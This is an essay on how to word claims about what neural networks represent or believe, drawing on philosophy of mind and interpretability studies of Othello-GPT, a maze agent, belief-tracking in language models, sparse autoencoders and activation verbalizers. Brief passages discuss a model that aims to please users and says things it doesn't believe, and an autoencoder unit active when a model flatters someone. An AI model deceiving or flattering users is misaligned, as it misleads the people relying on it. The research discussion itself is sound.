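The computer scientist Murray Shanahan argues that a bare language model does not really know anything, because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". One could say the same of the frame-predicting network and its pixels. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this confuses a system's goal with how it reaches that goal. Evolution selected people's ancestors for leaving descendants, not for knowing the truth, yet people know some truths because knowing them helped. Similarly, following car A could be a good way to predict pixels. This reply rebuts the claim that a predictor cannot track the truth, but it does not show that whatever does the tracking is a belief.

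Goldstein and Levinstein take Shanahan's other objection more seriously. A model's answers can change greatly when the prompt changes slightly, which makes it hard to credit the model with lasting goals or opinions. They suggest in reply that each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs, or that the model might have one stable aim, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it doesn't believe. The second reply is risky because almost any inconsistency could then count as a lie, so researchers would need internal evidence that the model represented the truth while it said something else.

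De re reports can hide how unstable a model's opinions are. Suppose a model answers that Greg is honest when a user calls him "my brother" and dishonest when a user calls him "the landlord". We can truthfully report both opinions as being about Greg, just as we can with Ralph's opinions about Ortcutt. But Ralph has two settled ways of thinking about Ortcutt, and each guides what he does. If the model's opinion changes with every new phrase, there may be no settled way of thinking about Greg behind any of the reports.

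The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a belief must be able to change. In her view, anyone who believes something is obliged to give it up when faced with strong contrary evidence, and nobody is obliged to do what they cannot do. A language model's weights stay fixed once training ends, so anything stored in them would fail this test. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model's activations can change within a conversation when it receives new information. The signal for car A meets Helton's requirement better than facts stored in the weights do, because new frames can correct it.

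Other sceptics mainly question whether a model's words mean anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, researchers cannot treat a model's answer as its own statement of what it believes, but this would not settle whether the model's internal states are beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine someone who repeats French sentences without knowing French. The sentences may mean nothing when that person says them, but the person still has plenty of beliefs. The argument does not apply to the frame-predicting network, because that network has no words.

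*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) attributes disputes about these models' abilities to deeper disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. If so, better probes may narrow the dispute over belief without ending it.

### Attitudes that need no mind

Chalmers wants researchers to be able to study models' attitudes before that dispute is settled, so he proposes a broader class of *generalized propositional attitudes*, which do not require a mind. The class includes both states of a thermostat that represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. It also includes the map a mouse navigates by and a bee's sense of its surroundings, although neither resembles a sentence. On this view, the network can have a model of the road according to which car A is about to turn off, without anyone having to decide whether the network believes this.

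The de re form fits this proposal well, because it doesn't require a concept of cars and the generalized attitude doesn't require a mind. The researcher still has to identify the attitude, since, as Chalmers stresses, the same content can be a goal, a prediction or a supposition, with very different consequences. If the frame-predicting network represents A as turning off the road, that state seems to be a prediction, because the network uses it to draw the next frame. In a driving system, a similar state could be an instruction to follow A round the corner. To tell them apart, a researcher could show the system A driving straight on. A prediction should change to fit what happened, whereas a goal should make the system act to change the situation.

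Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes the models people talk to as quasi-agents with *quasi-beliefs* and *quasi-desires*. A system has a quasi-belief if one can sensibly interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief. This definition copies interpretationism's account of belief, but Chalmers uses it only to define a new term and takes no position on whether quasi-beliefs are real beliefs. He thinks current models behave consistently enough to have many quasi-beliefs.

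On this proposal, a network that has learned only the rule that every car turns off at this junction quasi-believes of car A that it will turn off, much as it believes this by the latitudinarian standard. This is awkward because a quasi-belief requires only the right behaviour, whereas a generalized attitude can require an internal state that tracks A. A researcher who finds such a state but reports it as a quasi-belief leaves out the most interesting part of the finding. To capture that part, the behavioural tests would have to include cases that a network could get right only by keeping track of A.

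Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that one must eventually decide whether a model has a belief or only a quasi-belief. He notes that ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could count as having a quasi-desire to know more about the person typing, and he feels that ELIZA and a language model differ in more than degree. Chalmers can accept this, because the term "quasi-belief" is meant to postpone the decision. But readers may take it to mean "not really a belief" and think the postponed question has been answered.

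Whether a model has a belief or only a quasi-belief matters more for some purposes than for others. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes attributing attitudes to models in order to predict and steer them, as people do with one another. A quasi-belief may be enough for that. The article also discusses what people might owe to language models, and for that question the difference between a belief and a useful description of behaviour could matter.

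### Registering where a thing is

Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly offer something between tracking and belief in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind* (2013). They wanted to explain how infants, some animals and busy adults might predict what others will do without having to represent anyone's beliefs. Their central notion is *registration*. An individual registers an object at a place if it encountered the object there and has not since encountered it anywhere else. (Burge's sensory registration is a different notion, and need not involve an object at all.)

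Registration, like belief, can be incorrect and can help predict what an animal will do. The dog that chased a cat up a tree registers the cat at that tree. If the cat has moved to the next tree, the registration is incorrect, and the dog keeps barking at the wrong tree. An observer who knows what the dog registers can predict this without asking whether the dog has a concept of trees or understands that beliefs can be false. Davidson requires both for belief, but registration doesn't require either.

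Registration relates the dog directly to the cat and a place. The de re form fits registration most naturally, because there is no further question about how the dog thinks of the cat. But registration cannot explain how Ralph takes one man for two. If attitudes were only relations to objects and places, nobody could make that mistake. Jason Low and Joseph Watts (2013) looked for this limit in people watching an actor. Children and adults looked ahead to the right spot when the actor was wrong about where a thing was, but not when he was wrong about which thing it was. When asked directly, the adults could work out the second case too.

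Among the networks described so far, the retrained version of V-JEPA 2 comes closest to registration. Its estimate of a hidden ball's position stayed where the ball was last seen, which would be an incorrect registration if the ball had rolled on. But each clip had only one ball, so the network's state might have been about any ball at that place rather than that particular one. In Butterfill and Apperly's account, registration also has to guide action, so that an individual that wants the object acts as though it were at the registered place. A predictor has no desires, so its estimate doesn't guide action in this way.

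The frame-predicting network has the same problem with action, and "A will turn off" also involves more than A's location. One could extend the notion of registering so that a network registers other things about an individual, such as that its indicator flashed. A driving system that followed A out from behind the lorry and braked for it on that basis would then register A in a fairly full sense, whether or not one credits the system with beliefs. But each added attribute raises the same questions about coherence and combination.

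### What Anna believes and what the model believes

A language model can also keep a record of what somebody else believes. If a text contains "Anna believes the cup is blue", a state for the blue cup may belong to the model's record of Anna's beliefs rather than to its own view of the cup. In that case, an interpreter who finds the state and writes "the model believes the cup is blue" has mistaken Anna's belief for the model's.

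*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers questions about what characters believe. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains, or answer "unknown" if asked what she believes the bottle contains. An earlier version of the paper gives the model's accuracy as 95.7% on stories like this and 99% on stories that state who can see whom.

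As the model processes the text, it marks each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind and stores these marks together at the word for the drink. It does not work out Carla's belief at this stage. When the question comes, it uses the marks for "Carla" and "cup" to find the mark for the right drink, and then that mark to fetch the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call each of these steps a *lookback*.

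To test this, they ran the model on a second story in which Carla first fills her cup with tea and Bob then fills his bottle with water. They copied the activations at the last symbol of the prompt from this run into the run on the first story. The effect depended on which layer's activations they copied.

| Layers | Answer after copying | What the copied activations contain |
|---|---|---|
| 34 to 52 | Beer | A pointer to the first drink |
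| After 56 | Tea | The drink itself |

"Beer" is the correct answer for neither story. Carla's drink is the first one in the second story, and a pointer to "the first drink" leads to the beer when copied into the first story. Both effects appeared consistently across 80 examples. Swapping the activations at the drink words in layers 33 to 38 also redirected the model to the wrong drink, as the account predicts. When the text states that Bob can see Carla, the model uses a third lookback to add what she did to its record of what Bob knows.

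But no character in the basic stories has a false belief. Carla is right about the cup and Bob knows nothing about it, so a record of who filled what, plus a rule for "unknown", would give the same answers as a record of beliefs. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) uses texts in which a character's belief differs from reality, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then completes a sentence about either what Anna thinks or what is true.

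They put the two facts in random order, so a model could not succeed by repeating the last colour. Their main experiments used Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 models with about 7 billion parameters, because the 3-billion-parameter models they tried were unreliable. One of these smaller models scored 0.87 on a task about what a character had seen, but its accuracy differed by 0.28 depending on which event came last.

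Steele and colleagues searched for small parts of the activations that changed the answer when copied from one text to another. They found two, which had different functions.

- One part, the *value slot*, holds a colour. Copying it from a text with another colour makes the model give that colour. A slot found with questions about belief affected questions about reality 89% to 95% as strongly, so it does not mark the colour as Anna's belief or as the truth.
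- The other part, the *router*, is active at the question and selects which colour the model reads out. Copying it from a question about Anna into a question about reality makes the model answer with the colour Anna believes in, and brings no colour over from the other text.

The models largely use the same slot for beliefs stated in the text and beliefs inferred from what a character saw. In the base models, a slot found with one kind of belief controlled the other kind at 74% to 97% of its usual strength. After instruction training, transfer in one direction fell to 47% in Qwen. Only the inferred beliefs depended on what the character could see, and changing what the character could see reversed the answer in 99% of cases.

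Liu and Chen showed that an automatic search can find a route that the model does not normally use. Steele and colleagues therefore also removed the routers' directions during ordinary runs, which confirmed that the model uses them. The texts all come from a few templates, so the result may not hold for longer stories. Steele and colleagues decline to say whether any of these states meets Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for belief.

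If the result holds, a probe that reads "the cup is blue" from the value slot cannot show whose view that is, so the researcher would also have to examine the router. Even the reality router selects only what is true *according to the text*. No cup exists, and the model may treat the whole text as a supposition. A researcher could report that the model represents Anna as believing the cup is blue, that it represents the cup in the story as red, or that the model itself believes something. These experiments support the first two reports.

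They also leave open what sort of belief the model attributes to Anna. Each object in these texts has only one description, so a bare relation between Anna, the cup and a colour, much like registration, would be enough. A story like Ralph's could test for more. Suppose Anna sees Ben put a coin in the cup on the shelf but doesn't know that it is the cup her grandmother left her. She believes de re of that cup that it contains a coin, but she would not say that "my grandmother's cup" contains one. A model that records only which object her belief is about could not account for this.

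## How to word what was found

Anyone who reports Anna's belief has to choose between her words for the cup and their own. A researcher who writes "the network represents the cheese" makes the same choice, usually without saying which option they chose. The sentence may mean that the network represents something as being at a certain spot, and that this thing is in fact cheese. It may also mean that the network represents the thing *as* cheese, which would require some concept of cheese. Many readers will take it to mean the second, which is much harder to support.

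### Whose word is "cheese"?

The philosopher Robert Brandom, in *Making It Explicit* (1994), explains the difference by asking who is answerable for each word. In one of his examples, a defence attorney calls a witness trustworthy, while the prosecutor thinks the man is a pathological liar. The prosecutor can say that the attorney believes, *of a pathological liar*, that he is a trustworthy witness. The attorney would never put it that way. The prosecutor presents "trustworthy witness" as part of the attorney's belief, but "pathological liar" is the prosecutor's own claim, which the prosecutor has to defend if anyone objects.

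For Brandom, de re and de dicto are two ways of reporting the same belief. The de re report is stated partly from the reporter's point of view.

In "the network represents, of the cheese, that it is in the top left", the researcher can defend "cheese" by looking at the maze, but needs evidence from inside the network to defend "in the top left". Moving a word in front of "that" removes the need for such evidence, which makes the de re form tempting whenever the evidence is weak. Something must still come after "that", or the report attributes nothing to the network.

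### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network that steers an agent through simulated mazes. Other researchers had trained the network with a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always near the top-right corner. In new mazes, where the cheese could be anywhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner.

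The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations laid out like a coarse map of the maze. By inspecting them, the team found 11 that were active where the cheese was. They then replaced the activations in these channels with activations from another maze and checked the agent's most likely move at the fork where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. That move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent mostly through the cheese's location, though they seem to carry a little other information too.

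The team could also redirect the agent by setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value. The agent then often headed for the matching part of the maze instead of the real cheese. The team could not send it everywhere, and moving the real cheese steered it better than editing all 11 channels, so the network must have other ways of finding cheese that the team did not identify.

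At least four descriptions of the channels fit these results.

| What the channels mark | Test | Result if the description is right |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | Offer a blue piece of cheese and a yellow gem | They mark the cheese |
| A yellow thing | The same | They mark the gem |
| The agent's goal | Use mazes where the agent heads for the corner | They mark the corner |
| That piece of cheese | Add a second, identical piece | They mark one piece and stay with it |

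Mini and colleagues describe the channels as representing a goal. But the agent sometimes ignored the cheese, and sometimes the edited location too. When the team copied in activations from a maze where the cheese was far from the corner, the agent passed the cheese by, as it usually does when cheese is distant. The channels seem to mark a place where the agent might go, while something else determines whether it goes there. "Goal" is too strong a word unless it only means a possible destination.

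The last description is the least likely. The network computes each move from the current image alone, so it retains no record of which of two identical pieces the agent was heading for a moment ago. When the maze contains only one piece, a researcher can still truthfully say of that piece that the network represents where it is, but the network does not track the piece the way people track a white cross.

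Experiments on similar agents show how hard it can be to choose between the first two descriptions. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the training mazes. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, most agents went for the gem, which looks like good evidence for "yellow thing", but many preferred a green line to the yellow gem.

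The explanation probably lies in how the agent receives images, as three grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Yellow is high in red and green and low in blue. An agent that had learned to find its goal in the red grid would detect a yellow gem there but not a green line, while an agent that relied on the green grid would detect both. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think much of the difference between agents comes from which grid each one happened to rely on. If so, "yellow" was also the researchers' word, and "bright in the red grid" would be closer to what some of the agents used.

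Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained another 108 maze agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring, and tested them on 276 pairs of objects. The agents tended to favour objects that shared their goal's shape over objects that shared its colour. Neither study can settle what Turner's network represents, since the answer varies with the training and even with the seed. Someone would have to test that network with a blue piece of cheese and record the 11 channels as well as the route. The route alone would not be enough, because the channels might respond to both objects while later layers determine which one the network goes to.

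### Black and white, mine and yours

Nobody has yet run the test that would decide between the wordings for the maze, but in the board game Othello, researchers found that one wording fitted a network better than another.

Othello players take turns placing discs that are black on one side and white on the other, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves, such as "D3, E3". They then trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was empty, black or white. A probe that always answered "empty" would be right 52.95% of the time. Linear probes did poorly, and only more complex ones recovered the board well, so the network seemed to store it in a complicated form.

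In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that linear probes worked when they changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports accuracy of about 75% in every layer with the black and white labels, and up to 99.5% with "mine" and "yours".

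A little algebra shows how the labels can make such a difference. For an occupied square, let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. The disc's colour, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is then

b = m × t

If the activations encode m and t separately, they contain enough information to work out the colour. But a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of m and t, and no weighted sum gives their product.

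Suppose it is black's turn and there is a black disc on D3. "The network represents, of the black disc on D3, that it belongs to the player to move" can be true, because "black" is the researcher's word for the disc. "The network represents the disc as black" has much less support. The difference matters for interventions, because when black's turn ends, the network's state for an untouched black disc switches from "mine" to "yours". To turn a black disc white inside the network, a researcher has to push the activations in one direction on black's turns and in the opposite direction on white's. Nanda and colleagues made such changes along their probes' directions, and the network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

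Later work supported the new labels. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) notes that linear probes on chess-playing language models also succeeded with "mine" and "yours" and failed with "white" and "black". *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) explains the old probes' 75% accuracy by comparing each probe with a baseline that has only the record of where players placed discs, without any flips. The black-and-white probe was no more accurate than this baseline (a difference of −0.1 percentage points), while the probe for mine and theirs was 18 percentage points more accurate. So the old probes' partial success was not evidence that the network worked out the flips.

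"Mine" is still the researchers' word, not the network's. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) uses "current" and "opponent" for the same labels. These words fit the evidence equally well and do not suggest that the network has a sense of self. The same paper points out that squares and colours are distinct concepts in Othello, and that a collection of separate probes does not capture this structure. Even if a separate probe for each square succeeds, "mine" on D3 and "mine" on E3 may have nothing in common inside the network. They would need to share something if "mine" were a concept that the network can combine freely with any square.

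### One car, two indices

In the Othello case, choosing better words for the property improved the report. But sometimes the missing information is about the object, and better words for the object do not help.

The two opposite de re reports about Ralph and Ortcutt are both true, but nobody could predict from them what Ralph will do when Ortcutt walks in. Ralph may call the police if he takes Ortcutt for the man in the brown hat, or offer him a drink if he takes him for the man from the beach.

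A driving system with two cameras could be in the same position if each camera gives rise to its own index for car A and nothing in the system connects the two indexes. The front camera recorded the flashing indicator, so the system predicts from the front index's record that A will turn off. It predicts from the side index's record that A will drive straight on. Both predictions are about A, and both de re reports are true. Whether the system brakes depends on which index affects the brakes, and neither report contains that information.

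The researcher therefore has to find out how many indices there are and whether the system treats them as belonging to one car. One way is to give the system new information through only one camera, for example by letting only the front camera record A's brake lights. If the predictions based on the side index also change, the two indices are connected. If they don't, the researcher can write "through its front index, the system expects A to turn off". This wording restores the information needed to predict the braking, without any claim about how the system describes the car.

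Something similar may happen in language models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports that Paul Bogdan and Jack Lindsey found that a model can hold the same information about someone in two "slots", one for the person currently under discussion and one for people mentioned earlier. Only the first was available when the model was asked about that information directly. A model might therefore represent, of Greg, that he is a doctor, and still be unable to say so when asked. The model need not have mistaken one man for two, as Ralph did, but a de re report about Greg would be just as poor a guide to its answers.

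### Labels for millions of directions

Researchers chose the words "cheese" and "mine" by hand. A large language model has millions of directions, too many to label this way, so researchers have partly automated the search and the labelling.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network with a very wide middle layer, trained to reproduce another network's activations while keeping almost all of its own middle units at zero. In the Claude 3 Sonnet example that Chalmers discusses, only about 100 of 34 million units were active at a time. Each unit corresponds to a direction in the original activations, and researchers label it afterwards according to what activates it. Just under half of the units seemed interpretable, although Claude itself did the interpreting.

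One of these units is labeled "sycophancy" because it is active when the model flatters someone. Chalmers objects that a model can be sycophantic without using a concept of sycophancy, or even having one. The unit may reflect a habit or character trait. The model may have the explicit goal of being sycophantic, but the results do not show this. Rewording the claim de re does not help much, because we would still have to complete the sentence "The network represents, of this sycophantic reply, that...", and we cannot do so just from the fact that the unit is active during flattery.

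The usual way of scoring labels cannot detect this problem. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that a label's score depends on how well it predicts when the direction will be active in new text. Any description that is true of the right passages will score well. In mazes where cheese is the only yellow object, "cheese" and "yellow thing" would get the same score.

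Such a label can name an individual that has a name and comes up often in ordinary text. Some units are labelled "Rwanda" and "Rosalind Franklin", and just over half of London's boroughs seem to have a unit of their own. But Car A appears in only one clip, and an autoencoder's units are fixed once its training ends, so none of them can be reserved for a car that first appears afterwards. At best there might be a unit for the marker that the video network gives to whichever car has flashed. An automatic label based on many clips would then describe what the marker usually does, with something like "car that signalled", and the researcher would still have to add which car has the marker in this clip.

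### Putting activations into words

Newer tools take their words from the model's own vocabulary, or have a language model write whole descriptions.

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the *Jacobian lens*, which estimates what an activation disposes a model to say, now or later. For each layer ℓ, they calculate how strongly a small change in the activations h at that layer affects the activations at the end of the network, averaged over many positions in a thousand texts:

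J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ)

Multiplying an activation by J(ℓ) and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words. Some causal evidence also supports this reading. In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, and "Soccer" was high on the list just before it answered. When they swapped the directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

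Still, the model can use what a word stands for even when the word is not on the list. In another test, a passage broke off where an adjective had to follow. When the researchers asked for the next word, the model produced an adjective, but "adjective" did not appear on the lens's lists for the passage. When they asked what part of speech would come next in the same passage, the word did appear. The model used the property both times, but whether its label appeared depended on the question.

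The lens can show the names of some individuals. In a summary of the work, Anthropic gives the example of "France". Once the word is active, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. One expects this sort of reuse from a concept of an individual. But the basic lens covers only concepts that are a single token in the model's vocabulary, and even "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. A lens on a model that processes video could show little more for car A than "car", "grey" and perhaps "second".

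Those words might not belong together either. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" on it does not show how the three are connected. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested this with pairs of sentences with the same participants in opposite roles, such as a doctor who treats someone and a doctor whom someone treats. They varied the word order and grammar so that neither would reveal the roles. In three open models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, a linear probe on the full activations identified the roles almost perfectly. On the part of the activations that the lens reads, the probe did worse than on a random part of the same size. Identical lists from the lens for car A and car B would therefore be poor evidence that the network had confused them.

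A *natural language autoencoder* can produce whole sentences. One part, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector z and writes a description v. A second part, the reconstructor, turns the description back into a vector ẑ. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the reward as

r = −2(1 − cos(z, ẑ))

This is 0 if the two vectors point the same way, −2 if they are at right angles and −4 if they are opposite. A training penalty also discourages descriptions that the reconstructor could decode but people could not understand.

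A verbalizer could in principle output "the second of two grey cars, the one that flashed", which picks out only car A in the clip. But its reward depends only on whether the vector can be rebuilt from the whole description, so individual phrases may correspond to nothing in the vector. Gurnee and colleagues warn that such tools can produce made-up details.

The verbalizer may also copy the original text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version that received 12 neighbouring activations at once. Its descriptions repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens of the original text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens, without a description, accounted for 0.64 of the variation in the activations, compared with about 0.8 for the full system. According to the paper, this is not a major problem at present.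 It would be a major problem for anyone studying how a model represents an individual, because a verbalizer that copies "another man sits by the window" identifies the man in the text's words, whatever the model's marker stands for. To check for copying, one could swap the markers of the two men at the bar without changing the text. If the description reflects the markers, it should switch to the other man.

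Some researchers would rather coin new words. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argue that people need them for concepts that machines have and humans lack, and for human concepts that people want to teach to machines. In a first demonstration, they trained a new word that let users control the length of a model's answers. Chalmers similarly expects that some of what AI systems represent will need new notation. A coined word would suit a recurring property, such as whatever Othello-GPT represents when a disc is "mine". For a single car, a name such as "Car A" is enough, and using it avoids attributing any description to the network.

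### Could the evidence ever settle the wording?

Quine would have doubted that any of these tools could find the one right wording. In *Word and Object*, he imagines a linguist studying an untranslated language whose speakers say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", "rabbit part" or "rabbit stage". The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is *the same* gavagai as that one, but would first have to translate "the same". If the linguist translates it as "part of the same rabbit as", the answers fit "rabbit part" again. Quine concluded that rival translations could fit all possible evidence, and that there was no further fact about which was correct.

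The signal for car A might likewise stand for the car, the front of the car or the car's current stage.

Researchers who study networks can reply that they have far more evidence than Quine's linguist. Chalmers points out that Quine and Davidson restricted the interpreter to behaviour, whereas Lewis allowed all the physical facts about the subject. With a network, a researcher can also change one internal state at a time. "Black" and "mine" both seemed reasonable descriptions of Othello-GPT's states until linear probes and interventions separated them. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) then tested whether the board was also stored in another way. Its probes read the board from layer 5 with 99.4% accuracy. After the researchers removed the directions those probes used and trained new probes, accuracy fell to 33%, no better than chance. That layer therefore has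 no second linear copy of the board that a rival wording could describe, though it might have a non-linear one.

This reply works only against rivals that make different predictions. It cannot decide between "belongs to the player whose turn it is" and "does not belong to the player who is waiting", because for any occupied square both descriptions are true or both are false. Quine meant "rabbit" and "rabbit parts" to be impossible to separate in the same way, and he thought that even the complete physical facts would not settle which translation is right. Lewis later suggested that an interpreter should prefer more natural properties when everything else is equal, which would favour cars over stages of cars. That principle may be right, but no intervention could confirm it.

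For most purposes, the remaining uncertainty is harmless. If two wordings lead to the same predictions for every input and intervention, an engineer can use either. A more common problem is that two wordings lead to different predictions and nobody has checked them, as with "the cheese" and "the yellow thing".

### A model report

Lewis proposed a format for recording a person's attitudes, which Chalmers adopts for AI systems. Each entry gives the attitude (belief or desire), its strength, the time, a sentence that expresses the content, and whether that sentence is in the interpreter's language or the subject's. Chalmers gives the example of a log for a chess program, with one line for the goal of winning and another for a judgement, with a credence of 0.8, that a certain move will win.

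A report of a state about one particular thing also has to identify the state, the thing and the link between them. The table does this for the maze network and the video of the grey cars, assuming the tests on the cars turned out as the researcher hoped.

| Entry | Grey cars (imagined results) | Maze network |
|---|---|---|
| Internal state | One direction in the middle layers, from the flash until the end of the clip; no second index found | 11 of 128 channels, about halfway through the network |
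| Object, in the researcher's words | Car A, filmed on Monday | The piece of cheese in the current maze |
| Link | A's flash set off the signal, and A supplied its information throughout | The cheese's pixels in the current image; nothing carries over from earlier images |
| Property attributed | Will turn off at the side road | Is at this place on the grid |
| Tests passed | Identical twin, repainting, overtaking, occlusion; swapping the signal made B turn off | Copying activations changed the move in 40% of mazes, against 11% for the control; one edit partly redirected the agent |
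| Not shown | That the network lacks a concept of cars | Whether colour or shape matters; that the channels would stay with one of two pieces |
| Attitude claimed | Prediction | A record of location that can attract the agent |

Each column can also be summarized in one sentence for an abstract or headline. The first becomes "the network predicts, of car A, that it will turn off". The second becomes "the network represents, of the cheese, where it is", and a careful author would add that "cheese" is the author's word.
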